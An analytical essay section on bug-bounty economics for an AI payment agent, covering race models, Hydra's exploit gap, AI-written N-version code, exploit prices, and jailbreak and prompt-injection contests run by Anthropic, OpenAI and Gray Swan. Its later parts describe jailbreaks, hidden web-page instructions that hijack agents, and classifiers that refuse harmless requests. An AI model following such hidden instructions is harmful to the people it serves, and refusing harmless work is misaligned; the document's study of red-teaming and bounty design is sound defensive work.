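B = ½ × (D + W × c_w ÷ c_b − g) − ½ × c_w × (n + m) × (n + m − 1) ÷ (m × K)

Each extra dollar that an attack would cost the company adds 50 cents to the best bounty, and each dollar's worth of reputation takes 50 cents off. The company can therefore save money by publicly crediting people who report flaws. If AI makes searching cheaper for black hats but not for white hats, c_b falls and the bounty has to rise. If the black hats' advantage is large enough, the white hats have no chance of being first even at the best bounty.

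Freezes and reversals lower W, the amount an attacker expects to keep. If they cut W from $1 million to $500,000 in the invented case, the best bounty drops to $750,000, and the black hats' chance of being first drops from 40% to about 36%. The company then pays a smaller bounty and loses less often, even if each successful attack costs it as much as before.

Gal-Or and colleagues assume that hackers care only about average payoffs, that one winner takes everything, and that the company pays every valid claim. The main version of their model fixes the numbers of hackers, although an extension lets better white hats join when the bounty rises. The model also assumes that white hats always report and black hats always attack, which leaves out anyone who could do either. An owner therefore needs to calculate one bounty from the race and another from the report-or-attack condition, and the larger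 of the two is the safer choice.

### Paying for flaws that can't yet be exploited

In both calculations the bounty grows with the money at stake. This is also true in Hydra, a design that Breidenbach and colleagues proposed, but Hydra changes the program so that the owner can offer a much smaller share of that money. Several programmers independently write their own versions, called heads, of the same smart contract. A coordinating contract holds the money and sends every instruction to all the heads. If their answers agree, it carries out the instruction. If they differ, at least one head must be wrong, so the coordinating contract cancels the instruction, pays a bounty to whoever sent it and shuts the program down. An "escape hatch" then returns the funds to their owners or moves them to a safe account.

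A thief now has to find an input that makes every head give the same wrong answer. Breidenbach and colleagues call the resulting advantage the exploit gap:

gap = (chance that an input exploits at least one head) ÷ (chance that it exploits the whole program)

With a gap of 1,000, only one in 1,000 inputs that exploit at least one head can be used to steal the money. If three heads each fail independently on 1% of inputs, the gap is nearly 30,000.

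Consider a black hat who has found a flaw in one head. They can claim the bounty now, or keep quiet and look for a flaw that defeats every head. If they wait, a white hat may report any flaw in the meantime, which shuts the program down and leaves the black hat with nothing. Let a be the speed at which all the white hats together find flaws, divided by the black hat's own speed. The black hat wins this race with a probability of 1 ÷ (a × gap + 1), so claiming the bounty pays better if

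bounty > balance ÷ (a × gap + 1)

If the black hat works as fast as all the white hats together, a is 1. A $10 million balance then needs a bounty of about $909,000 at a gap of 10, $99,000 at a gap of 100, and $10,000 at a gap of 1,000. If the white hats together are ten times slower than the black hat, the bounty at a gap of 1,000 rises to about $99,000.

The formula could mislead an owner who wants to save money, because it treats the white hats' speed as fixed, whatever the bounty. Hardly anyone will search for long to win $10,000, and if nobody searches, *a* falls to zero and the required bounty rises to the full balance. The bounty therefore still has to be large enough to keep white hats looking. A bounty set this way also does nothing to persuade a black hat who has already found an exploit against every head to report it. Hydra makes that case rare but doesn't change the thief's choice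 when it happens.

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated the gap from an old NASA experiment in which several teams wrote the same program. A majority vote among three versions had reduced some kinds of failure only about fivefold, and critics had cited this result to argue that extra versions weren't worth the money. Requiring all three to agree works much better, because one correct version is enough to stop an error. All three versions failed together at least 75 times less often than a single version did, and the average gap was about 4,400.

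The drawback of this protection is that the program stops whenever the heads disagree. A follow-up article, *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, argues that financial systems can usually tolerate a stop, and points out that stock exchanges already halt trading after unusual price changes. A company whose agent pays suppliers could probably manage a day without payments, but a hospital or power station might not be able to cope if its system stopped. The escape hatch also needs special care because there is no second version to check it against.

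On a blockchain, a black hat can also exploit the way people claim the bounty. Transactions are visible before they enter a block, and anyone can pay a higher fee to have theirs processed sooner. A black hat who has kept a flaw secret could watch for somebody else's claim and then get their own processed first. They would lose nothing by waiting, so the bounty would once again have to match the whole balance. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore let white hats disguise a claim as an ordinary payment to a new address and reveal its purpose later. Each claim requires a deposit, so a black hat can't afford to keep filing claims just in case. For a $100,000 bounty and a week-long race, the researchers calculated that a $278 deposit would be enough.

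The team tested the idea on a token contract and a betting game, each with three heads written in different programming languages. They found several flaws in every head, but none that affected all three. They also reviewed nine past failures of smart contracts and judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six. The three it might not have stopped included the two costliest, at $300 million and $180 million.

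### When the versions share a flaw

Hiring people to write three versions of a program is expensive, but AI agents can now do it for very little money. Two agents may still make the same mistake, especially if they learned from the same material. If all the versions share a flaw, they give the same wrong answer, so the system doesn't detect the attack and the thief gets the money.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave agents from five systems the specification of a missile-launch program from a famous 1986 experiment with human programmers, and the agents wrote versions in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test, and Ron and colleagues ran these versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had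 been independent. Most of the shared failures had the same cause. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents used the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Versions by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that writing several versions is worthwhile. With a majority vote, the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Hydra's stricter rule should do better. In the test, 27 of the 48 versions made no errors, so about 92% of the possible groups of three contain at least one error-free version. No error could have got past such a group unnoticed. However, the test inputs were random, whereas a thief would look for the rare inputs on which every version fails.

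Evidence on unusual inputs is less encouraging. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that would be possible if the versions failed independently, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where an attacker would presumably start. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Using different models helped, and the stronger models had more distinctive failures, although many of the 12 were already old or small when the study was done.

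Neither study measured the exploit gap, so an owner who relies on AI-written heads should assume a small one. If one in 20 inputs that break at least one head breaks every head in the same way, the gap is 20, and the $10 million fund needs a bounty of about $476,000. That is well below the $1 million from the 10% rule but far above the few thousand dollars suggested by the NASA data.

Even perfectly independent programmers can share a flaw if it lies in their instructions. For example, the company's payment policy might tell the agent to pay approved suppliers but not cover what happens when a supplier changes its bank account. Every head may then follow the policy correctly and still pay a thief who has sent in new account details. Hydra also needs a task with one correct answer. Checking recipients and payment caps is such a task, but reading invoices with an AI model isn't, because two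 good models may reasonably disagree about an ambiguous message, and the company would pay bounties for disagreements that don't reveal a flaw.

### How researchers respond to higher pay

All of these calculations assume that white hats search harder for more money. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, which gave researchers a chance to test this. The reward table had changed little since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues at Google Research, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. It draws on records of 957 separate flaws reported by 487 people, and uses two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed for comparison.

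They measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the pay doubles the number of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
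| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The response was strongest for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, where rewards had risen the most. Reports of these flaws rose by three a month, from roughly one every three months, and the estimated elasticity was 7.24. This estimate is based on only a handful of flaws and has a 95% range of 2.2 to 32.4, so it supports little beyond the claim that pay had a strong effect on reports for these systems.

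Google's monthly payments in this data rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. That would be poor value for minor flaws but excellent value for a flaw that exposes $10 million. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and researchers already in the programme shifted towards the most valuable targets. The share of reports about mid-level systems fell by half.

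Cause and effect are uncertain here. Wang and colleagues found clear evidence of a sudden jump in July 2024 only for the most sensitive systems. Leaving out Google's cloud products removed the increase in the total number of flaws, though not the increase in valuable ones. The elasticities also depend on what Google actually paid, which rises when people send in better reports as well as when Google raises its rates. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% with no change in the published rewards.

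Sridhar and Ng were more sceptical in an earlier study. According to Oyama and colleagues, the study used more than 3,800 monthly records from programmes on HackerOne, a large bounty platform, and found that the number of reports typically responded little to the size of the bounty. Sridhar and Ng inferred that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money. Google's overall elasticity was also low, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are hobbyists or people who find a flaw by chance, while a small group of professionals seeks out higher bounties. An average over everyone would hide how the professionals respond to bounties, even though they find most of the flaws that matter.

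For the company with the payment agent, this evidence favours one very large bounty for any method of moving money without permission and modest payments for everything else. The Google data ends in 2024, before AI tools changed the work. White hats have limited working hours, but they can now run three times as many agents when a bounty triples, so pay may have a larger effect on the number of flaws found than it did before. Nobody seems to have measured this yet.

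### What an exploit sells for

Someone who finds a flaw can sell the exploit instead of reporting it or using it to steal. The bounty therefore has to be higher than both the sale price and the value of an attack.

Published prices for the most valuable exploits have far exceeded the bounties for the same flaws. In 2018, Breidenbach and colleagues reported that Apple paid at most $200,000 for a flaw, while Zerodium, a company that bought exploits for resale, offered $1.5 million for some ways of breaking into an iPhone. They also cited an estimate that critical flaws could sell on the grey market for 10 to 100 times the bounty. Apple has raised its rewards since then, so the old ratio is a poor guide to today's. Wang and colleagues still describe brokers' offers as orders of magnitude higher than bounties, but add that brokers want only a narrow range of flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research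 on underground markets where exploit prices were similar to or higher than legitimate bounties. These findings probably differ because the brokers were bidding for rare exploits that work on millions of phones, while the underground sellers dealt in more ordinary ones.

Recent payments for reports are often small by comparison. A breach of OpenAI in 2026 earned the finder $6,500. This is more than Google's average of $4,175 after the increase, but half of what Google paid for exceptionally good reports. Whether $6,500 was too little depends on what the flaw exposed and who else would have paid for it. If a broker would have offered $1 million, the company was relying on the finder's honesty or fear of prosecution.

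For the payment agent, an exploit's sale price depends on how much of the money a thief could keep. A buyer planning to rob the $10 million fund would pay no more than the attack was worth, which is $5.1 million with no recovery and $0.9 million if the company can recover 75% of the money. The company's freeze makes the exploit less valuable to sell as well as to use. The seller might accept much less than these amounts, since the buyer takes on most of the risk of being caught.

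A freeze doesn't lower the price of an exploit that makes an AI system reveal private files or give forbidden answers. The buyer wants information, which the owner can't take back, so the bounty has to compete with the full market price. There is also no account balance to help the owner set the bounty, and the owner may not know what such a flaw is worth to a buyer until an exploit is for sale.

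## Deciding who may test the system, and when

A bounty can only motivate people who are able to examine the system. The company with the payment agent could let anyone test a copy of the agent and claim the bounty, or it could invite a few researchers and show them the guardrail's rules. It could also let defenders test the agent for some weeks before outsiders can use it.

A public programme can reach people the company has never heard of, such as the two inventive attackers behind half the successes in Uchibeke's contest. An invited group is easier to manage, and its members can see details that the company wouldn't publish, but the company has to know whom to invite. Giving testers a head start lets the company fix flaws before thieves look for them, but it delays the launch and achieves little if nobody has time to make the repairs.

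A public programme may attract fewer serious searchers than the size of the crowd suggests. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models public and invited programmes and finds that in a very large crowd, only the people with the lowest search costs take part. If even the most efficient researcher spends $10,000 on a search, $50,000 in prizes can support at most about five searchers, because six couldn't all expect to break even.

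### Why hidden systems attract black hats

Security specialists have long rejected "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works protects it, mainly on the basis of experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support this view with a game-theoretic argument. In their model, hackers choose between an open system, which is free to examine, and a closed one, which costs something to examine. An open system might have public documentation, a bounty or a promise not to sue researchers. Only the first person to find a system's flaw gains from it.

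Suppose two equally skilled hackers each have a one in five chance of being a black hat. A flaw is worth $100,000 to a white hat and $1 million to a black hat, and examining the closed system costs $50,000. A hacker who examines a system alone finds its flaw. If both choose the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first.

If white hats choose the open system and black hats the closed one, a hacker has an 80% chance of meeting a rival in the open system and a 20% chance in the closed one. The hacker's chance of being first is therefore 60% in the open system and 90% in the closed one.

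| | Expected gain from the open system | Expected gain from the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| White hat | $60,000 | $90,000 − $50,000 = $40,000 |
| Black hat | $600,000 | $900,000 − $50,000 = $850,000 |

Neither kind of hacker gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The closed system improves every hacker's odds by the same 30 points, but only a black hat gains enough from that to cover the cost. A black hat finds the closed system's flaw 36% of the time, and otherwise nobody examines that system. A white hat finds the open system's flaw 96% of the time. The hackers split this cleanly only because they are equally skilled. In Park and Park's version, skills vary, and black hats are merely more common among those who examine the closed system.

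Obscurity gives some protection in the example because usually nobody examines the closed system. This protection fades as the number of hackers grows. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, a black hat is more likely to be first in a closed system than in an open one. The proof requires that black hats have more to gain than white hats, especially among the most strongly motivated hackers, and that at least some white hats can examine open systems without effort or expense, as people do when they come across a flaw by accident.

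The number of hackers needed depends on how much the rewards for white hats and black hats differ. Park and Park calculate that if one hacker in five is a black hat and black hats earn twice as much on average, between 6 and 28 hackers are enough, depending on the cost of entry and the spread of skills. If white hats earn 95% as much as black hats, the range is 15 to 4,303. These figures are cautious upper limits.

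The result can fail if the closed system is too expensive for anyone to examine. In the example this happens above $500,000, because even a black hat who escapes a certain rival gains only half of $1 million. The result may also fail if every hacker has to pay something to examine an open system, as Gersbach and colleagues assume. Only the most motivated hackers in a very large crowd would then examine either kind of system, and black hats could be equally common in both. Park and Park argue, but do not prove, that open systems would remain safer for realistic numbers of hackers. The model also stops when somebody finds a flaw, so it leaves out the possibility that the owner never fixes it.

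Under the model, the company with the payment agent has good reason to invite a group of testers. The harm comes from the cost of probing a closed system, which deters white hats more than black hats. An invitation removes that cost for white hats only. In the example, a white hat with free access to the closed system would expect to earn $90,000 there, compared with $60,000 in the open one. The company would need identity checks to tell white hats from black hats. AI agents could also weaken the sorting by making closed systems cheaper to probe. In the example, white hats start to examine the closed system too once the cost falls below $30,000.

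### When more searchers cost the owner more

Park and Park leave out what a bounty programme costs the owner and how much the owner searches for flaws in-house. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, covers both. It calls bounty programmes "coopetition", a mix of cooperation and competition, because the owner is trying to recruit people who might otherwise attack. A bounty divides hackers into newcomers who would not have searched without it, would-be attackers who now report flaws, and attackers who could still make more from an attack.

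In an invented example, an exploited flaw would cost the company $1 million. One hacker could make $800,000 from an attack and another $600,000. The hackers and the company each decide how much to spend searching for the flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first equals their share of the total spending. The company then offers a $600,000 bounty, just enough to persuade the second hacker to report the flaw. The table shows the equilibrium in each case, with two newcomers joining the search in the last column.

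| | No bounty | Bounty | Bounty and two newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's spending on its own search | $250,000 | $215,000 | $178,000 |
| Spending by the hacker who always attacks | $185,000 | $189,000 | $178,000 |
| Chance that an attacker is first | 51% | 38% | 33% |
| Company's total expected cost | $761,000 | $707,000 | $711,000 |

With a bounty in place, the company loses less when an outsider finds a flaw first, so it cuts back its own search. The remaining attacker then faces less competition and searches slightly harder. The chance of an attack still falls because one of the two attackers now reports flaws for the bounty instead of exploiting them, and *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* proves that, in its model, a bounty programme always improves security overall. In the simple race model used earlier to set the bounty, by contrast, black hats searched equally hard whatever the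 white hats did.

The newcomers add competition, which discourages the remaining attacker and makes an attack less likely. But the company pays the bounty more often, sometimes for flaws it would have found itself, and its total cost rises slightly. If there are many newcomers and they are not very good at finding flaws, the extra payments can cancel out the benefit of the programme. A company that cares mainly about security should still welcome them.

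A large crowd can also lower the bounty. The company can't tell who would otherwise have attacked, so it has to offer everyone the same amount, and a high bounty becomes expensive when many newcomers compete for it. The company may then cut the bounty below what would-be attackers need to report flaws instead. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although its highest listed reward was $10,000. Apple has partly addressed this problem by paying at most half of the maximum for a report with only a basic demonstration and requiring a working exploit for the full amount.

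Governments can make matters worse by applying the same policy to every company. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* measures a programme's value to society by the losses from attacks and the effort that everyone spends searching for flaws. It leaves out the bounty, which only moves money from one person to another. By this measure, companies tend to set bounties too low. Either a fine for security breaches or a subsidy for bounties would raise them, but the two policies have opposite effects on how much a company searches for flaws itself.

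In the model, a company that is bad at finding flaws already searches too much, because every flaw it finds saves it a bounty. A fine makes it search even more, even though outsiders could do the work with less effort. A company that is good at finding flaws searches too little, because it ignores the effort it could save outsiders, and a subsidy makes it search even less. The model therefore supports fines for capable companies and subsidies for the others. It covers a single flaw and assumes that everyone knows how much effort searching takes everyone else, so it predicts the direction of these effects better than their size.

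### Planting a flaw to improve the odds of a prize

A researcher may spend weeks on a system and earn nothing because it has no flaws, or none the researcher can find. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the owner plant an artificial bug, a known and harmless flaw with its own prize. For the payment agent, this might be a fictitious supplier that the guardrail wrongly accepts, in a test copy that controls no money. The planted flaw has no value to the owner, but its prize attracts researchers by making a search more likely to pay, and some of them will find real flaws.

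In one of their examples, converted here into dollars, a company invites two researchers and has $50,000 for prizes. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth $200,000 to the company. Searching could cost each researcher anything from zero to $100,000. The company can offer the whole budget for the real flaw or set aside about $16,000 of it for a planted flaw that every searcher will find. If both researchers find the same flaw, one of them wins the prize at random. The amounts in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

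| | No planted flaw | One planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher will search | $12,100 | $22,200 |
| Chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Expected value of finding it | $11,800 | $21,000 |
| Expected prizes paid | $2,900 | $9,900 |
| Company's expected gain | $8,800 | $11,100 |

The company gains about a quarter more, but its expected prize bill more than triples to $9,900, of which about $6,300 goes to people who find the planted flaw. Gersbach and colleagues set aside $21,400 for the planted flaw, but by their own formula this attracts slightly more searching than is best. If the budget were above $94,000, the company would do just as well by raising the real bounty instead. One planted flaw is enough, because splitting the money among harder ones attracts fewer searchers.

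The company also has to prove that it planted the flaw. Otherwise, when a tester finds a real flaw, the company could claim to have planted it and pay the smaller prize. It can either ask a notary to record the change or publish a commitment, a digital seal that reveals nothing at first but later lets anyone confirm what the company changed.

In the model, a researcher who starts a search looks for every flaw. In practice, someone might find the easy planted flaw, collect the prize and stop. This seems more likely with AI agents, whose operators can end a run as soon as it wins a prize. A planted flaw may therefore work best if it lies deep enough in the system that researchers search the important parts before reaching it.

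### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders can be given a head start with the tools for finding flaws, as well as with the system under test. Guo and colleagues recommended in 2025 that AI developers give defenders early access to strong models. Anthropic did this on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. It withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was skilled at hacking, and shared it with selected defenders. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

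By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Patching was slower when Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies using a weaker, publicly available model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster largely because they were repairing their own code.

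In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, nine weeks after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The industry normally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, so many of the reported flaws were probably still unpatched. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so attackers didn't gain everything the partners had.

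Defenders kept part of their advantage after the release. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported in August that business customers could have the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 scan their code. Customers received the results but could not use the model directly, which should make it harder for a thief posing as a customer to use it against somebody else's system.

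Repairs to open-source software remained slow. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its count makes the project look worse than it was. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found in the same record that maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers, so they had patched about 12% of the findings they knew about. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products.

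VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The head start may have worked, or few of the flaws may have been useful to attackers, and it's hard to tell which without a comparison group. The evidence on repairs is clearer. A head start helps most when the owner can change the code directly, as the company with the payment agent can. That company should base the length of its head start on how quickly it can make repairs.

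### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Giving defenders early access to a model is more valuable if attackers who later use it find only flaws that the defenders have already fixed. If each run turns up different flaws, attackers will still find plenty that the defenders missed.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it scans the code, and each scan is independent. An owner who scans ten times has a 35% chance of missing the flaw, while an attacker who scans 100 times will almost certainly find it. If the owner scans 50 times, the chance of missing it drops to about 0.5%. At $3 a scan, that costs $150, which is trivial for a company protecting $10 million, though checking the warnings will cost more. There may also be some flaws that the model never notices. More scans with that model won't reveal them to either side, but a different model might.

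No published experiment seems to have given the same model to separate attackers and defenders and compared what they found. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's public record, where the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 between early September and early November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the flaws first. Duplicates made up only 4.4% of all findings, but nobody had yet checked most of the rest, so the true overlap could be much higher. The record doesn't show whether the other finders used the same model, a different one or no AI.

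In earlier tests, different agents often found the same flaws and made the same programming mistakes, but Mythos Preview exploited a contract that every other model in its test had failed to exploit. An owner should therefore scan many times with the strongest model available and then try several others.

The owner of a payment agent should also find more flaws than a thief using the same model, because the owner can give the model the source code, the agent's instructions and the payment policy. The company loses some of this advantage if it publishes that material for a public programme, so it has good reason to finish its own scans and the invited tests first.

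## Paying for better AI guardrails

Part of the company's guardrail is easy to test because a fixed rule either stops a payment to an unapproved recipient or doesn't. In Uchibeke's trials, such a rule let no forbidden payment through. The rest relies on an AI model to judge whether an invoice is genuine, whether a supplier has already billed for the same work, and whether a request to change bank details really came from the supplier. An owner who wants to pay people to find flaws in that judgement faces problems that ordinary software bounties mostly avoid.

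A model can answer the same message differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, write that Google's staff can't always tell whether a report is mistaken or describes something that happens "about once every hundred times". At that rate, someone who runs the test 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the problem.

Attackers can also exploit the same weakness in a model with endless different wordings. Adding a missing check to ordinary code usually removes the flaw, but an attacker can rephrase or translate a blocked message until it works again. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Brown and Jaycox explain that this rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its guardrails. A model may have infinitely many of them. Google left jailbreaks out of its programme partly for these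 reasons.

Fixes that strengthen guardrails can also block legitimate work. Anthropic invited 183 people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous material. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding the kind of jailbreak that would have earned the top prize of $15,000, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. In July 2026, Anthropic described a similar trade-off in Claude Fable 5. It had widened the model's "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic also expects Fable 5 to block work on bug bounties, because attackers use the same techniques. White hats can therefore lose a tool for testing other products when a company strengthens the guardrails on its own.

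OpenAI left model safety out of its first bounty programme in 2023. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company said such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is fair, but an owner who pays only for discrete bugs gives nobody a reason to report the weaknesses that matter most in a payment agent. The owner can instead define a breach in advance and pay for anything that meets that definition.

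### Defining a breach

Testers might run an attack 100 times on a copy of the payment agent, starting each run from a clean conversation. The attack would count as a breach if the agent approves a payment the company doesn't owe in at least five runs and a thief could take at least $5,000 a day this way. Two attacks would count as one flaw if a single acceptable fix stops both.

Five successes in 100 is a lower bar than the one in the rules that OpenAI (2026) published in March for reports of hijacked agents, which require an attack to work at least half of the time. A low success rate can still matter because a thief can often try more than once. The table shows how quickly the odds of at least one success rise if the tries are independent.

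| Success rate per try | Chance of success in 3 tries | In 20 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The right threshold therefore depends on how soon the owner would notice the failed tries. A company that locks out a sender after three suspicious messages can reasonably ignore an attack that works 1% of the time, unless a thief can pose as 30 different suppliers. Hidden text on a web page is worse, because every agent that visits the page gives the attacker another try. At a 5% success rate, a page that 1,000 agents read would hijack about 50 of them, yet OpenAI's rule would exclude a report of this attack. The rule does save staff from chasing attacks they can't reproduce.

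The rules also have to state the number of runs. With a 50% threshold and only ten runs, an attack that really works 40% of the time would pass more than a third of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would fail about one time in six. More runs reduce the effect of luck. The owner can reduce it further by paying in proportion to the measured success rate, so that a tester who just misses the threshold still earns something.

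The harm threshold covers a whole day because a thief could otherwise stay below it by sending many small invoices. It should also leave out harm that an attacker could do just as easily without the AI system. Google's (2023) rules for its AI products already excluded answers that anyone could find online.

Harm is harder to measure when the guardrail protects information. Quartz (2026) reported in July that, in Anthropic's view, the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. The scale adds up scores for how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets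 a 0, and the other factors aren't scored.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can find Log4Shell. If an owner tied bounties to a scale like this, a report could lose its value while waiting in a queue, so the owner should score it as of the day it arrived. Under the draft, Anthropic can raise a score above the calculated sum but can't lower it. A bounty with the same rule would protect researchers from an owner who understates severity to save money.

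The rule for duplicates is based on BountyBench, the 2025 test of AI agents on real software flaws. In one of its cases, any customer of a web service could delete another customer's project because the program didn't check who owned it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent had found this flaw by running its exploit on the original program and on a copy with the missing check added. If the exploit worked on the original but failed on the copy, it must have relied on the check being missing.

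The company can treat forged invoices in the same way. Suppose two testers fool the agent, one with an English invoice and the other with a French one. If the fix for the English invoice brings the French one below the 5% threshold, the testers found the same flaw. If the company only blocks a few English words, the French invoice still works and the company owes a second bounty. This gives it a reason to repair the underlying weakness. The fix must also be acceptable, meaning that it leaves genuine invoices alone. Otherwise, the company could merge unrelated reports by making the agent refuse almost everything.

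### Contests that pay for a successful attack

The 2024 Freysa game counted a breach as the agent releasing the prize pool. Players paid for each message, so an attempt was worthwhile only if its chance of success multiplied by the pool exceeded the fee. If fees alone filled the $47,316 pool, the average message cost about $140. A player facing the final pool would need only a 0.3% chance of success to justify that fee.

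The prize pool grew with every failed attempt until somebody won. An owner could use a game like this to estimate how much money it takes to attract a successful attack, although one game gives only one figure. The design did little to improve the guardrail. Nobody earned anything by repairing it, and since much of the prize came from the losing players, the people who built the agent had less of their own money at risk.

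Anthropic tested its classifiers in public in February 2025 and let people take part for free. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Four teams got through all eight levels and shared $55,000, or about 18 cents per exchange across all participants.

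How many teams broke the guardrail depends on what counts as a break. HackerOne reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many forbidden questions. Another team's jailbreak was borderline universal, and two teams passed the levels with several separate jailbreaks. A rule that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have recognised one clear winner instead of four. OpenAI later offered more for universal jailbreaks in its 2025 challenge for GPT-5, with $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to get answers to five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation.

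Prizes also attract attacks that a fixed test can miss. Anthropic measured a drop in successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% with its first generation of classifiers. That is a large improvement, but it describes an average attack, and the best attack matters more when a guardrail protects money or dangerous knowledge. The four winning teams were far more skilled than the average attacker.

Such attackers are becoming harder to find because fewer people are both able and willing to do the work. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when the contest began in 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. The most successful tester was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the work now takes much more technical skill because the models are more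 robust and testers must set up attacks on whole agents.

The contest's newest challenge offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hid instructions in material an agent would come across during a task, such as a web page. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until early November, which probably made it harder to win with an attack prepared months earlier. A human contestant has to operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

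### What the AI companies' programmes pay for

Unlike a contest, a standing programme can pay for flaws all year round. In the first year it rewarded reports about its generative AI products, Google received over 140 of them and paid more than $50,000. Brown and Jaycox say that about one in six reports led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's other programmes. Google opened a separate AI programme in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000. By then, it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The new programme still excluded jailbreaks, although Google had earlier planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

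Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, and it gives accepted testers free access to a copy of the guarded model. OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology through a private programme. Its public safety programme covers hijacked agents and other abuse but excludes jailbreaks, and it pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

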